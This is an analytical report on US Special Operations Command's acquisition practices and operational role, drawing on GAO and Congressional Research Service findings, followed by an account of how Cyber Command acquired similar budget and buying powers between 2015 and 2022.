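SOCOM's smaller size explains more. In 2018 it had about 500 people working on acquisition, while each military department had between 35,000 and 57,000. In fiscal year 2017 the Navy's budget for Virginia-class submarines was more than two and a half times SOCOM's entire procurement budget. The Pentagon sorts its programmes into categories by cost and gives Category I the most oversight. In 2018 the military departments had 150 Category I programmes, and SOCOM had none.

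Because most of SOCOM's programmes are small, relatively junior officials can approve their progress. GAO found that the acquisition executive directly made such decisions for less than 10 per cent of programmes in 2026 and left the rest to subordinates. Smith reportedly called the command's ability to move fairly fast "a function of scale".

Lighter scrutiny also makes problems easier to miss. The Nunn-McCurdy Act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the cost of a major programme rises by 15 per cent or more. The Congressional Research Service cited the Silent Knight Radar, which helps special operations aircraft follow the terrain and was then expected to cost at least $391.7 million. Its cost could have doubled without requiring a notification, because the programme would still have been too small to count as major.

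SOCOM's habit of modifying existing equipment probably helps too. In the late 1990s it had an Army depot modify the Humvee, a standard military vehicle, to carry special operations teams. It also bought modifications for the Army's Chinook helicopter. According to Defense Media Network, six of these Chinooks carried and resupplied the first Special Forces teams in northern Afghanistan in 2001. They could refuel in flight and operate at high altitude, and some of their round trips took 11 hours.

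This habit also makes Geurts's figures hard to interpret. When SOCOM modifies a Chinook, the Army has already spent the years and money needed to develop it. Comparing SOCOM's modification with a service's programme for a new aircraft would make SOCOM look far more efficient than it is.

Another common explanation is that SOCOM's buyers work close to the people who use the equipment. Smith said his staff understood which needs were urgent because they shared a headquarters with a command that was running missions. He added that operators would often accept an "80 percent" solution if it arrived sooner. The Senate Armed Services Committee had praised the same closeness in 2003, but only for purchases below Category I, so the advantage of closeness is hard to separate from the advantage of being small.

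The Congressional Research Service made a good case that legal powers do not explain SOCOM's speed. It had much less evidence about what does explain it, or about how much faster SOCOM is. It relied heavily on interviews with current and former SOCOM officials and on business articles about how nimble small companies are. It did not compare how long SOCOM and a military service took to make similar purchases, which would have been a more direct test.

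### A failed submarine

The Advanced SEAL Delivery System was a small submarine for carrying Navy SEALs secretly to their targets. It had considerable problems with cost, schedule and performance, and was cancelled in 2009. The Congressional Research Service counts this failure partly in SOCOM's favor. Supporters of the command's methods argue that it benefits from failing faster as well as from succeeding faster, because a buyer who drops a bad idea early can try something else. Geurts similarly argued that a buyer who moves five times faster than an opponent has room to fail four times.

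The dates do not fit this explanation well. The research organisation RAND published a study of the programme's problems in 2001, and GAO called for closer oversight in a 2003 report. The programme was not cancelled until 2009, so SOCOM did not fail fast here, whatever it gained from doing so elsewhere. The submarine was also a new and complex vessel, while the command's reputation rests on small purchases and modifications.

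### Nine programmes in 2026

GAO's June 2026 review examines more systematically how SOCOM handles its large programmes. GAO chose nine of more than 80 programmes. Five were in Category II, the highest cost category in which SOCOM had programmes, and the Assistant Secretary had marked the other four for special attention. The review therefore shows little about the small purchases for which SOCOM is best known.

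The auditors compared each programme's latest estimates with its original goals. They also asked officials how many of 12 development practices each programme fully used.

| Programme | What it provides | Schedule | Practices fully used (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent Knight Radar | Terrain-following radar for aircraft | Early by 1 year, 8 months | 9 |
| AC-130J | Gunship | Early by 1 year, 1 month | 11 |
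| MH-60M Block I Upgrade | Improvements to a Black Hawk helicopter | Early by 6 months | 10 |
| Dry Deck Shelter Extension | Larger version of a chamber that submarines carry for divers and small craft | Early by 6 months | 4 |
| MH-47G Block II | New version of a Chinook helicopter | Late by 7 months | 7 |
| Dry Combat Submersible | Small submarine | Late by 1 year, 7 months | 3 |
| Mk 18 Mod 1 | Underwater drone | Late by 2 years, 5 months | 3 |
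| Armed Overwatch | Light attack and surveillance aircraft | Late by 2 years, 10 months | 3 |
| SEAL Delivery Vehicle Mk 11 | Underwater craft for SEALs | Late by 4 years, 9 months | 3 |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because GAO measured each programme against a different milestone: full operational capability for the SEAL Delivery Vehicle, the start of full-rate production for Armed Overwatch, and delivery of the seventh system for the underwater drone. SOCOM has since set later dates for the first two and considers both on time. It also got permission to field the SEAL Delivery Vehicle and the Dry Combat Submersible before they had all their planned features, so users did not have to wait for the final versions.

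Officials gave several reasons for the delays. The Covid-19 pandemic disrupted testing and suppliers. Armed Overwatch adapts a civilian aircraft, and getting the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the added military equipment took a long time. The SEAL Delivery Vehicle had trouble getting certified for deep water. The underwater drone was late partly because of production work that the Navy funded and SOCOM did not control, so SOCOM depended on the Navy's schedule even though it had its own budget.

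GAO noted that the services' own programmes, including those for a Navy ship and an Air Force helicopter, have had similar problems. But it did not compare how often SOCOM and the services miss their dates, so the review does not show whether SOCOM is faster.

### Practices and delays

GAO drew the 12 practices from its earlier research on successful companies, which design, test and produce in repeated cycles. They start with a "minimum viable product", a version with just enough features to be useful to customers, and add the rest later. Many also use a digital twin, a virtual model that is updated with data from the real product. At SOCOM, only the AC-130J programme fully used a digital twin for testing.

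These practices appear to help. In the table, three of the four early programmes fully used nine or more of them, while four of the five late programmes used only three. The exceptions are the Dry Deck Shelter Extension, which was early despite using four, and the new Chinook, which was late despite using seven.

The evidence is limited because it covers only nine programmes and because GAO relied on officials to describe their own work, although it followed up on some answers. The officials already knew whether their programmes were late, which may have affected how they described their methods.

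The type of equipment may also affect whether a programme runs late more than the practices do. All four maritime programmes reported only three or four practices, and three of the programmes were late. Four of the five aviation programmes reported at least seven, and only one of those four was late. Building an underwater craft may be harder than improving an aircraft, and harder to do in quick cycles, which would explain both the delays and the smaller number of practices. Age could also play a part, as officials working on the Dry Deck Shelter said its original design predated methods such as digital twins.

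The four early programmes also all added to or improved existing equipment, such as a transport aircraft or a submarine's shelter, though GAO did not examine this pattern. It fits the view that SOCOM does best when it modifies other people's equipment. But an existing design does not guarantee speed, since Armed Overwatch also started from an existing aircraft and was almost three years late.

Programmes in the review ran late even when they worked closely with users. Eight of the nine reported that they fully used early feedback from users during design, including at least four of the five late programmes. The Dry Combat Submersible, the underwater drone and the SEAL Delivery Vehicle were all at least 19 months late, though their officials described extensive early and continuing involvement by users. Users' comments led all three programmes to redesign their anchors, which officials believed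 would save time and resources in the long run.

Working closely with users may still have made the equipment better. Officials on the Black Hawk upgrade said users had identified the need for a filter to keep debris out of the engines. But almost every programme listened to its users early on, so this cannot explain why some were ahead of schedule and others behind.

GAO recommended that SOCOM write the development practices into its buying policy, and the Pentagon agreed. It had also agreed to four similar recommendations in 2023, for a group of programmes meant to move especially quickly, but had not yet carried them out.

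### What the cost figures measure

SOCOM appears to have done better on cost than on time. Only the new Chinook exceeded its cost goal. Three of the late programmes limited their costs by using fixed-price contracts, under which the contractor generally pays for any overrun.

The figures come from the programmes themselves, however, and GAO found the reporting weak. SOCOM's policy requires programme managers to enter their current cost estimates in an online portal. None of the eight programmes required to do so had entered a total, and two of the nine took several months to give GAO their latest estimates. The senior officials overseeing the programmes said they paid more attention to whether the money was being spent on time. The missing estimates also make it harder for the Assistant Secretary's staff to monitor the command. SOCOM was moving to a new portal that requires users to enter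 a programme's cost when they create it, but SOCOM's policy did not specify how often to update the figure.

A programme can also meet a goal for total cost by buying less. SOCOM originally planned to buy 75 aircraft for Armed Overwatch. It cut the number to 62 and then, in the 2027 budget request, to 53, as Aviation Week's *SOCOM Again Cuts OA-1K Fleet* reports. The requirement is still 75, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Cuts Back on Skyraider, Wants 100 Small Drones*. The latest cut came after the 2025 estimates that GAO used, so it does not explain the programme's good result in the review. But a future total cost within the original goal would be less impressive, because SOCOM would be getting 22 fewer aircraft.

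The cuts resemble those the services used to make to special operations projects. SOCOM now has to choose between its own projects, and as it reduced the Armed Overwatch fleet, it put more effort into small drones that would fly with its larger MQ-9s. Members of Congress may still resist the cuts. A House subcommittee proposed an extra $1.3 billion for SOCOM in 2027, enough for about half of the command's list of unfunded items, and Traders Union reports that the Armed Overwatch aircraft was among them.

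## How far does Special Operations Command use the forces it prepares?

SOCOM normally prepares forces for other commanders to use. The U.S. Code makes preparing special operations forces SOCOM's "principal function". Unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise, the commander of the region where a mission takes place commands it. SOCOM's commander takes charge of "a selected special operations mission" only if one of those two officials orders it.

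Accounts of SOCOM often miss this limit, perhaps partly because of the command's own publicity. U.S. Special Operations Command's *2026 Fact Book* (2026) gives both jobs equal weight in its mission statement, which begins by saying that the command "develops and employs" the world's best special operations forces.

### One mission under two commanders

Suppose an armed group seizes American aid workers in a coastal country in West Africa, and the Pentagon wants to send a team of Navy SEALs from the United States to rescue them. SOCOM has trained the team, bought its boats and judged it ready.

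Under the default rule, the commander of Africa Command has authority over the mission and the SEALs. That officer decides when the team goes in and whether to call the mission off, subject to orders from the President and the Secretary of Defense. Africa Command's special operations headquarters in Stuttgart plans and controls the rescue. SOCOM's commander can give advice but is not in the operational chain of command.

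Now suppose the President puts SOCOM's commander in command of the rescue. The SEALs and their boats are the same, and the Navy still pays and promotes the SEALs. But the operational chain of command now runs from the President and the Secretary to SOCOM's commander, who would probably work through the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), the headquarters for the most sensitive missions. Africa Command might supply bases and aircraft, but its commander no longer decides when to launch.

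The difference matters most if someone doubts that the team or its boats are good enough. In the first case, an officer who had no part in preparing them decides whether to rely on them. In the second, the officer responsible for training the team and buying the boats makes that decision.

The law does not limit how often the President or the Secretary may make this exception. In practice, SOCOM still supplies other commanders on a large scale, sending them both units and the headquarters to run special operations, as GAO described in a 2022 review.

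### Planning, coordinating and commanding after 2001

SOCOM gained a larger operational role after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to the command's official history, President George W. Bush made it the lead command for planning and synchronising operations against terrorist networks and, "as directed", for conducting them. The 2004 Unified Command Plan, which gives each combatant command its missions, formalised this role. The plan is classified (Feickert 2012, *The Unified Command Plan and Combatant Commands*), so the public knows of the change only from official summaries.

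According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2025), synchronising meant that SOCOM reviewed and ranked the other commands' plans for fighting terrorism. It then recommended to the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, how to share out forces and resources. This gave SOCOM influence over a worldwide campaign, but to command an operation it still needed direction from above, as it had since 1986.

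A later Pentagon strategy for the war on terrorism went somewhat further by naming SOCOM's head the "supported combatant commander", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SOCOM Takes Lead in New Strategic Plan*. A supported commander has the main responsibility for a task and can expect help from other commanders, who keep command of their own forces.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Special Operations Forces (SOF)* (2020), the emphasis on planning limited SOCOM's ability to deter new threats and build relationships with foreign militaries. The command proposed that it also synchronise the deployment of special operations forces around the world and, when directed, their use. It would still have needed the regional commanders' approval.

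Most of SOCOM's later assignments have also been to coordinate. In 2016 the Obama administration gave it the lead in coordinating the Pentagon's work against weapons of mass destruction. By 2025 it was also the "coordinating authority" for countering violent extremist groups and for the military's online influence operations, according to *Statement for the Record* (2025) by Colby Jenkins, then the acting civilian overseer of special operations, and General Bryan Fenton, then SOCOM's commander. A coordinating authority can require other organisations to consult it but cannot make them agree.

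JSOC is the part of SOCOM most clearly involved in operations. The Pentagon created it in October 1980, more than six years before SOCOM, and it is now one of SOCOM's subordinate commands. SOCOM's 2020 fact book described JSOC's work as studying requirements, standardising equipment, running exercises and developing tactics. The 2025 and 2026 editions add that it "conducts special operations" when directed. SOCOM was adding an existing role to its fact book, since JSOC's commander had led it during the invasion of Grenada in 1983. The newer wording does not specify how often SOCOM's commander, rather than a regional one, commands JSOC's missions. Official documents confirm that SOCOM's authority grew after 2001, but they do not say how many missions it commanded.

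### The regional headquarters

A change in 2013 mostly added to SOCOM's work of preparing forces, though it looks like a large transfer of operational power. Each regional commander has a special operations headquarters, such as the one in Stuttgart that would run the African rescue. In February 2013 the Secretary of Defense moved "combatant command" of these headquarters from the regional commanders to SOCOM. In this sense, combatant command is the broadest authority a commander can hold over a unit. The transfer made SOCOM responsible for organising, training and equipping the headquarters.

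The regional commanders kept operational control, the authority to direct forces on missions. SOCOM therefore builds Special Operations Command Africa, and Africa Command uses it. The services still supply most of the people, ordinary equipment and logistics that the headquarters need.

SOCOM had asked for the change, and every other combatant commander, service chief and service secretary agreed to it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The purpose was to make staffing and abilities more consistent across the headquarters. The regional commanders may have agreed because they no longer had to maintain the headquarters but could still direct them.

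### Growth and deployments

Special operations forces grew from 33,000 people in 2001 to around 70,000 in early 2018, when they were working in 90 countries, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). Their numbers then levelled off. SOCOM requested about 73,900 positions for fiscal year 2021, and the Congressional Research Service put its strength at about 70,000 in November 2026. Its newest component, from the Space Force, was activated in October 2026.

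Special operations forces also grew relative to the rest of the military. At the end of fiscal 1993 they made up less than 2 per cent of the armed forces and received slightly more than 1 per cent of the defense budget, according to Collins's *Special Operations Forces* (1994). By 2025 they made up 3 per cent of the armed forces and received a little under 2 per cent of the budget.

SOCOM requested a then-record $13.6 billion for fiscal 2019 and $13.0 billion for 2021. The 2021 request included $3.6 billion for the extra costs of deployments to Afghanistan, Iraq and elsewhere in support of regional commanders, so SOCOM pays part of the cost of missions that other officers command. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $1.5 billion more for SOCOM than the year before, according to SOAA. Most of the increase was for operations and maintenance, which would rise from $9.7 billion to $10.9 billion.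 That category covers training and upkeep as well as missions.

Jenkins and Fenton reported that more than 6,000 special operations troops were deployed in over 80 countries on any given day in 2025. This is about a tenth of the force, but the force includes civilians, support staff, trainees and reservists, so the burden on the units that deploy is much heavier than that share suggests.

The deployments were also concentrated in one region. During the war in Afghanistan, a Pentagon official told a Senate panel that over 80 per cent of deployed special operations forces were in Central Command's region, which includes the Middle East and Afghanistan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Afghanistan Effect* reported that some had come from units meant to specialise in South America or the Pacific, and that expertise on other regions had declined. Using the forces for that war made them less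 prepared for work elsewhere.

### The 2020 review

In August 2019 General Richard Clarke, then SOCOM's commander, ordered a comprehensive review of his force's culture and ethics. Commanders had recently sent a SEAL platoon home from Iraq after a drunken party. More serious cases included the killing of an Army Green Beret in Mali, of which SEALs and Marine Raiders were accused, and the conviction of two Special Forces soldiers for smuggling cocaine.

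The review team included serving members of special operations and conventional forces. It made 55 week-long visits and interviewed about 2,000 people, from junior troops to senior officers, according to Army Times' *Special operations has an entitlement problem* (2020). A second team of former special operations personnel, Pentagon leaders and academics advised them. Brigadier General Frank Donovan, a Marine, said he changed the review's focus after a few weeks because he found that the real breakdown was in leadership, discipline and accountability.

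The review, dated 23 January 2020, concluded that SOCOM did not have a "systemic ethics problem". But it found that the command's focus on "employment", the military's word for using forces, was in some instances harming leadership, discipline and accountability (SOF News' *USSOCOM Report on SOF Culture and Ethics*).

The harm had several causes. Special operations units are supposed to train together before they deploy, but experienced leaders were in such demand overseas that commanders took them from units in the middle of training or from jobs as instructors. The units they left had to train and discipline themselves for months, and junior leaders had fewer people to learn from. Troops who had seen combat became models for the others, seemingly regardless of their conduct.

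Commanders were also reluctant to remove a skilled fighter for misconduct, because doing so would leave a gap in the unit. Clarke said he once had doubts about a soldier's character but let him deploy because the soldier's leaders insisted that they needed him in combat. The soldier went on to commit crimes.

The review called for SOCOM to manage its "institutional bias towards employment" and put resources back into preparation, according to *Review finds no systemic ethical problems in Special Ops* (Garamone, 2020), an article from the Pentagon's news service. In a memo to the force quoted by KVIA, Clarke wrote that the focus on missions had come "at the expense of the training and development of our force".

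The 16 recommendations included bringing home troops who were not needed overseas, having one office at SOCOM's headquarters track everyone deployed, and creating a leadership course for junior officers. SOCOM had received similar warnings before. The review found that it had carried out only some of a 2011 study's recommendations. Those changes eased some symptoms but left how SOCOM used its forces largely unchanged. RAND likewise told Congress that systemic problems had been neglected while operational priorities came first.

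The review is good evidence that preparation had suffered, because SOCOM was criticising itself and many of its own people described the problem. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because interviews inside the force cannot show whether a different division of powers would have worked better. A command reviewing itself is also more likely to recommend better leadership than giving up one of its roles.

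By April 2021 SOCOM had cut deployments significantly, according to *After War Zone Scandals, Special Operators Are Curbing Deployments* (2021). The review may have contributed, and Clarke told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that a team was working on a "sustainable tempo" and other changes. But when the review came out, Clarke said that fewer troops were deployed than in the previous few years, so the decline had already begun.

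### Crises and modernisation in 2025 and 2026

Demand has since risen again. Jenkins and Fenton reported that the combatant commands' demand for special operations forces to help deter adversaries grew by 35 per cent between 2023 and 2025. They also reported that SOCOM's crisis response work, which includes operations the President orders at short notice, had been more than 170 per cent above the annual average of the decade before over the previous three years. In 2024, for example, special operations forces stood ready to help evacuate embassy staff from Niger, Chad and Lebanon.

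The cost of these crises rose by more than 250 per cent between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. SOCOM paid for past deployments itself, which drew money away from modernisation. Separating the organisations that build forces from those that use them is supposed to prevent this kind of diversion. The services cannot take money from SOCOM's protected budget, but the command's own missions can still consume it.

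A year later, SOCOM's civilian overseer, Derrick Anderson, and its commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, described similar pressure in *Statement for the Record* (2026). They told the Senate that readiness and missions "take precedence" when resources are short, although modernisation remains a critical priority. They also said that SOCOM tests new technology with the same operations and maintenance money it uses for current operations and crises.

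This order of priorities protects readiness for today's missions more than preparation for future ones. But people can wear out even when a command puts readiness first. In a 2024 GAO report, officials, serving members and veterans said the high pace of operations was one of the difficulties special operations personnel face when they leave the military.

Both statements to the Senate were partly appeals for support, and the percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. Some of the demand was for training, which takes up troops' time but also prepares them. Combatant commands' requests for special operations forces in 2025 included 17 more exercises than in 2024.

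### War or structure

Two decades of war, rather than SOCOM's combined powers, could explain most of this strain. Clarke blamed nearly 20 years of continuous conflict for unbalancing the culture. The default rule supports this explanation. Regional commanders normally used the forces, so SOCOM would have faced their requests even if it had no operational role.

The conventional Army was overworked too, although the people who build its forces are mostly separate from those who use them. In 2016 its operations chief said that units were as busy as at the height of the Iraq deployments a decade earlier, according to *Army operations tempo near wartime high* (Sheftick, 2016). Many exercises in Europe and elsewhere had replaced some of the fighting. In 2020 the Army called its own pace "unsustainable" and planned to reduce it, but Task & Purpose reported two years later that the plan seemed to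 have been abandoned. In March 2026 GAO described long-standing readiness problems across the military and warned that fatigue could make them worse.

But long wars cannot fully explain the overuse. GAO's *Military Readiness* (1996), published five years before the September 11 attacks, found that deployments had increased among special forces, electronic warfare units and others. Demand for special operations forces also rose after the war in Afghanistan ended. Electronic warfare units had no command like SOCOM, so a shortage of specialists may lead to overuse whoever commands them.

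SOCOM's structure may still have made the problem worse. *Spec Ops Culture Sets Conditions 'Favorable for Inappropriate Behavior,' 4-Star Says* (2020) reports that the review attributed the high pace to global demand and a culture focused on missions, and found that this pace "erodes readiness". A service chief who gets too many requests for troops has a clear reason to object, because the chief's job is to keep the service prepared. SOCOM's commander has the same reason, but since 2004 has also been responsible for a worldwide campaign that needs those troops. This could make requests harder to refuse, though the interviews cannot show how often it did.

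A better test would compare special operations units with conventional units that deployed equally often in the same years, such as Army helicopter battalions. Researchers could measure time at home, cancelled training, misconduct, and how often leaders left in the middle of a training cycle. If both groups had similar problems, the pace of deployment would be the likely cause. If special operations units did worse, possible reasons would include SOCOM's structure, but also the units' secrecy, the kind of people they select and their missions.

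A comparison within SOCOM would avoid some of these difficulties. If combining the two roles causes strain, units should show more of it when SOCOM's commander directs their missions than when a regional commander does. Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison because much of JSOC's work is secret.

The available evidence suggests that demand explains the pace of deployments better than SOCOM's structure does. The structure matters more for modernisation funding, because SOCOM had to pay for crises from the same budget that was meant to prepare its forces for the future. A comparison with the military services would help test this, since a service might also cut long-term projects when an unexpected operation leaves it short of money.

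## How did Cyber Command come to hold similar powers?

Cyber Command gained its powers through four laws that Congress passed between 2015 and 2022. The first let it buy some of its own tools. The second made it a combatant command modeled on SOCOM, and the other two gave it control of its teams' budget and an office to run the systems those teams share. Congress also changed the model over time, so that Cyber Command's principal mission is now to direct operations, while SOCOM's principal function in law is still to prepare forces.

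### From two task forces to a combatant command

In the 2000s the Pentagon had one organisation for defending military networks and another for offensive cyber operations. Both answered to Strategic Command, the combatant command best known for its nuclear weapons. On 23 June 2009 Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, ordered the creation of Cyber Command, which absorbed both organisations. According to the Congressional Research Service, the new command at first received people, equipment and other resources from the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects sensitive government networks. Cyber Command reached full operational capability in 2010.

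Cyber Command was still subordinate to Strategic Command, whose head stood between its commander and the Secretary of Defense. It also had no standing teams until later. Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, dates the authorisation of the Cyber Mission Force to 2012. The services supply the force's 147 offensive, defensive and support teams, and Cyber Command uses them (DefenseScoop, 2025). General Rudd now leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, a dual-hat arrangement that has existed since the command was created.

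Congress ordered Cyber Command's promotion to full combatant command in December 2016, and on 15 August 2017 President Trump directed the Pentagon to carry it out. The promotion took effect in 2018. Trump's order, which the U.S. Code reproduces, transferred Strategic Command's cyber responsibilities to Cyber Command and made it the "Joint Force Provider" and "Joint Force Trainer" for cyberspace. A joint force provider broadly recommends which forces should go to which commanders, and a joint force trainer sets common standards for them. The order therefore gave Cyber Command part of the job of building cyber forces as well as the job of using them.

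### Why cyber tools are a special case

A tool for breaking into a computer network usually depends on a flaw or a setting in someone else's software. The owner can remove the flaw with a routine update, perhaps without knowing that anyone was using it. Defensive tools also go out of date as attackers change their methods. A military service plans its spending long before Congress provides the money, so a tool could be useless by the time anyone can pay for it, whereas an armoured vehicle would lose much less of its value over the same period.

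Cyber teams also discover what they need while they work. A team that finds unfamiliar malicious software on an ally's network may need a modified program within days, and it knows better than a distant buying office what the program has to do. SOCOM's buyers make a similar argument for working close to users, but a cyber tool can stop working when an enemy installs an update, which rarely happens to equipment such as radios.

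Another concern was that teams from different services would struggle to share data and tools on the same mission if each service chose its own equipment. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each supply teams, and each already organises them in its own way.

The December 2022 law on the command's shared systems reflects both concerns. It calls for a common design and for "continuous delivery pipelines", which keep adding improvements to software without holding them back for a finished version. It also requires a regular way to move new technology from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, into operational use.

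Congress seems to have had a different reason for giving these powers to Cyber Command than to SOCOM. In the 1980s, Congress mainly complained that the services kept spending special operations money on other things. It passed the cyber laws more because the buying system could be too slow and too divided, even when the services meant well. Giving Cyber Command the authority to buy solves only part of that problem, because its purchases still have to follow the usual procurement rules.

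### 2015: a limited power to buy

Section 807 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2016, which became law in November 2015, let Cyber Command's commander develop and buy equipment specific to cyber operations. Cyber Command was still under Strategic Command then, and Congress didn't require its promotion until more than a year later. The order was different for SOCOM: the command came in 1986, the authority to contract in 1987 and control of the budget in 1988.

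Congress treated the new power as a trial, capping spending under section 807 at $75 million a year and setting the authority to expire at the end of September 2021. The authority continued past that date, and in a June 2026 statement Rudd listed acquisition among the powers the command uses.

Cyber Command's legal basis for buying also differs from SOCOM's. The section of the U.S. Code that governs SOCOM gives its commander the authority of a "head of agency". Cyber Command's equivalent, section 167b, has no such clause and refers to section 807 instead. Section 167b does include one of the checks on SOCOM, an inspector general on the commander's staff who audits purchases and contracts.

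### 2016: a law copied from special operations

The original section 167b, enacted in December 2016, followed the special operations law closely. The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2016) gave the command the "principal function" of preparing cyber forces for their missions. All cyber operations forces stationed in the United States belonged to it unless the Secretary of Defense directed otherwise. The commander's duties included developing tactics, validating and ranking requirements, proposing budgets, running specialised courses and monitoring promotions. A civilian, the Principal Cyber Advisor, supervised this work, much as an assistant secretary does for SOCOM.

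Congress copied Special Operations Command's rule that the regional commander takes charge of a mission unless the President or the Secretary of Defense directs otherwise. Under this rule, Cyber Command would mainly have provided forces to other commands.

The regional rule works reasonably well for a hostage rescue, which happens in one place, but it is harder to apply to a network. Suppose a criminal group has members in Eastern Europe, rents servers in Asia and attacks a port in South America. Three regional commanders could each argue that the mission to stop the group falls in their area. Even a purely defensive mission can cross regions. Rudd told the Senate that systems in one region often depend on others "hundreds or even thousands of miles away".

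In December 2017, before the command's promotion took effect, Congress repealed the whole rule, including the regional default and the requirement for a special order. The notes to the Code do not explain why, but geography is a likely reason.

For the next three years, the law still described preparing forces as the command's principal function. Congress deleted that sentence in the defense act that became law on 1 January 2021. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations*, the command's "principal mission" is to "direct, synchronize, and coordinate military cyberspace planning and operations". The commander kept all the duties for preparing forces.

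The same act that widened the command's operational role also meant that it no longer automatically receives all cyber forces in the United States. The Secretary of Defense now assigns it forces through the Pentagon's regular process for distributing them, and the rest stay with other combatant commands or their services.

In practice Cyber Command both leads its own operations and supports those of other commands. One of its subordinate commands, the Cyber National Mission Force, defends the country against foreign hackers. In 2025 it carried out more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions, in which its teams search other countries' networks for intruders with those countries' agreement. Another subordinate command protects the Pentagon's networks. Four other headquarters, each under a service's cyber commander, support the other combatant commands. During the 2026 operation in Venezuela,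 for example, Cyber Command supplied cyber operations and intelligence for a mission led by Southern Command. A regional commander can still lead a campaign, but the law no longer presumes that this officer commands its cyber operations.

### 2021: control of the budget

Cyber Command's authority to buy was of limited use while other organisations decided how much to spend on its teams. Section 1507 of the defense act for fiscal 2022, which became law on 27 December 2021, gave the commander enhanced budget control, which is responsibility for planning, budgeting and spending the money "to train, equip, operate, and sustain the Cyber Mission Forces".

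Cyber Command gained its budget powers in two stages. From January 2022, the commander controlled how the Pentagon spent money that was already in the budget. Starting with fiscal 2024, the commander also planned future spending and wrote a Program Objective Memorandum, which SOCOM had gained the right to write in 1988. Cyber Command also sends Congress budget papers separate from those of any service. The arrangement was fully in force by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Following new authorities, Cybercom says it’s making progress on correcting readiness*.

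Section 1507 excludes military pay and allowances, as well as the services' support for facilities. These exclusions keep Cyber Command from becoming a service. It can pay to train and equip service members, but it can't set their pay.

Enhanced budget control is easiest to understand through a particular purchase. Suppose an Air Force team that defends military networks needs more sensors, the equipment it uses to look for intruders. If the Air Force controlled the money, it would weigh the sensors against aircraft, fuel and everything else it needed, and Cyber Command could only ask it to buy them. Under enhanced budget control, the process has four main steps:

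1. Cyber Command confirms that the team needs the sensors and ranks them against the needs of other teams.
2. It includes their cost in its own budget request.
3. Congress provides the money.
4. The Air Force can carry out the purchase, but the commander controls what the money is for. The Air Force can't decide to spend it on aircraft instead.

According to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025), Cyber Command's purchasing budget for fiscal 2024 included 65 Air Force sensors at $220,000 each, or $14.3 million. It also included $468,000 for Air Force programme support, which suggests that Air Force staff managed some of the work. The budget listed a further $7.9 million for Army sensors, $14.9 million for Navy sensors and $4.6 million for Marine Corps sensors. The four services' sensors made up $41.7 million of the $53.5 million that Cyber Command budgeted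 for data and sensors that year.

The Air Force still pays the airmen who use the sensors. If it leaves positions on the team empty, Cyber Command can't use the sensor money to fill them.

In fiscal 2025, a single entry for Cyber Command replaced the separate entries for each service. It listed 58 sensors for $60.9 million, with contracting through the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. For 2026, Cyber Command planned to buy 51 more and have its own contracting officer sign the contracts.

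It is harder to tell whether this saved money. The average sensor cost about $406,000 in the 2024 budget and $1.05 million in the 2025 budget. But the command may have been buying different equipment, and it was developing a new standard kit for its defensive teams. The services' sensors had also varied in price, from $220,000 for the Air Force's to $786,000 for the Navy's.

Training changed in a similar way. General Timothy Haugh, then the commander, said in 2024 that Cyber Command used to ask each service to increase its training budget. With enhanced budget control, he said, the command could put "a significant amount of money" into advanced training itself. The services still recruited people and taught them initial skills, but to the command's standard. Some of the command's money still went through a service. Its 2024 purchasing budget included $8.5 million for advanced training, of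 which $7.0 million was for the Air Force.

The special operations budget has one legal protection that is missing from section 1507. According to notes in the U.S. Code, the 1986 law allowed only the Secretary of Defense to revise special operations programmes and budgets that Congress had approved, and only after consulting SOCOM's commander. Section 1507 relies instead on the Cyber Command commander's control of spending.

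Neither law stops the Pentagon's leaders from cutting a command's budget request. For 2026 the Department of Defense cut Cyber Command's request for infrastructure purchases from $37.7 million to $10.0 million. It attributed $18.5 million of the cut to a cheaper contract and software licences the command no longer needed. The other $9.2 million went to "current administration priorities".

### 2022: an office for shared systems

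The command's most important equipment is a group of connected systems called the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) lists six elements:

- cyber weapons and tools
- data and sensors
- infrastructure from which teams carry out operations
- a cloud and data platform
- a training environment
- a system for command and control

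The infrastructure includes the Joint Common Access Platform, which the budget documents call a "common firing platform". It lets teams operate against approved targets while avoiding detection and limiting what the targets can learn about who is responsible.

The six elements have to work together. A defensive team might collect data with a sensor, for instance, and store it where an offensive team can study it. But the military departments managed the programmes, so no organisation had both the responsibility and the power to make them fit together.

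Section 1509 of the defense act for fiscal 2023, which became law in December 2022, required the Secretary of Defense to create a program executive office inside Cyber Command. The office's head is the technical authority for the whole architecture and reports to the command's acquisition executive. The Secretary must give the office enough power to "compel and enforce compliance" with its decisions. The commander alone decides what the systems must be able to do. The Principal Cyber Advisor and two senior Pentagon officials for acquisition and research oversee the office.

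The law also requires the military departments to hand over management of the programmes by 23 December 2027, or sooner if the office has enough staff and money and the commander judges that the time is right.

The transfer was still incomplete in June 2026, 18 months before that deadline, when Rudd called the architecture's components "Service-managed". The Pentagon was also still working to give the command milestone decision authority, the power to approve a programme's move from one stage of development to the next. Without it, a commander can set a programme's requirements and control its money but needs someone else's approval to move it forward.

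Rudd reported that common standards had already made it easier to develop tools and move data between the systems. He gave no figures, and he was describing his own command's work to the committee that helps write the laws that govern the command.

DARPA and the command also run Constellation, a programme required by section 1509. It aims to get new technology through the "valley of death", the period after a research agency has finished with an invention but before any military organisation has budgeted for it. A command with its own money can fund the technology during that period. This is probably one of the clearest advantages of giving a budget to the command that will use the technology and knows what it needs, although the public evidence does not show how many tools have reached teams this way.

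### How much money the command controls

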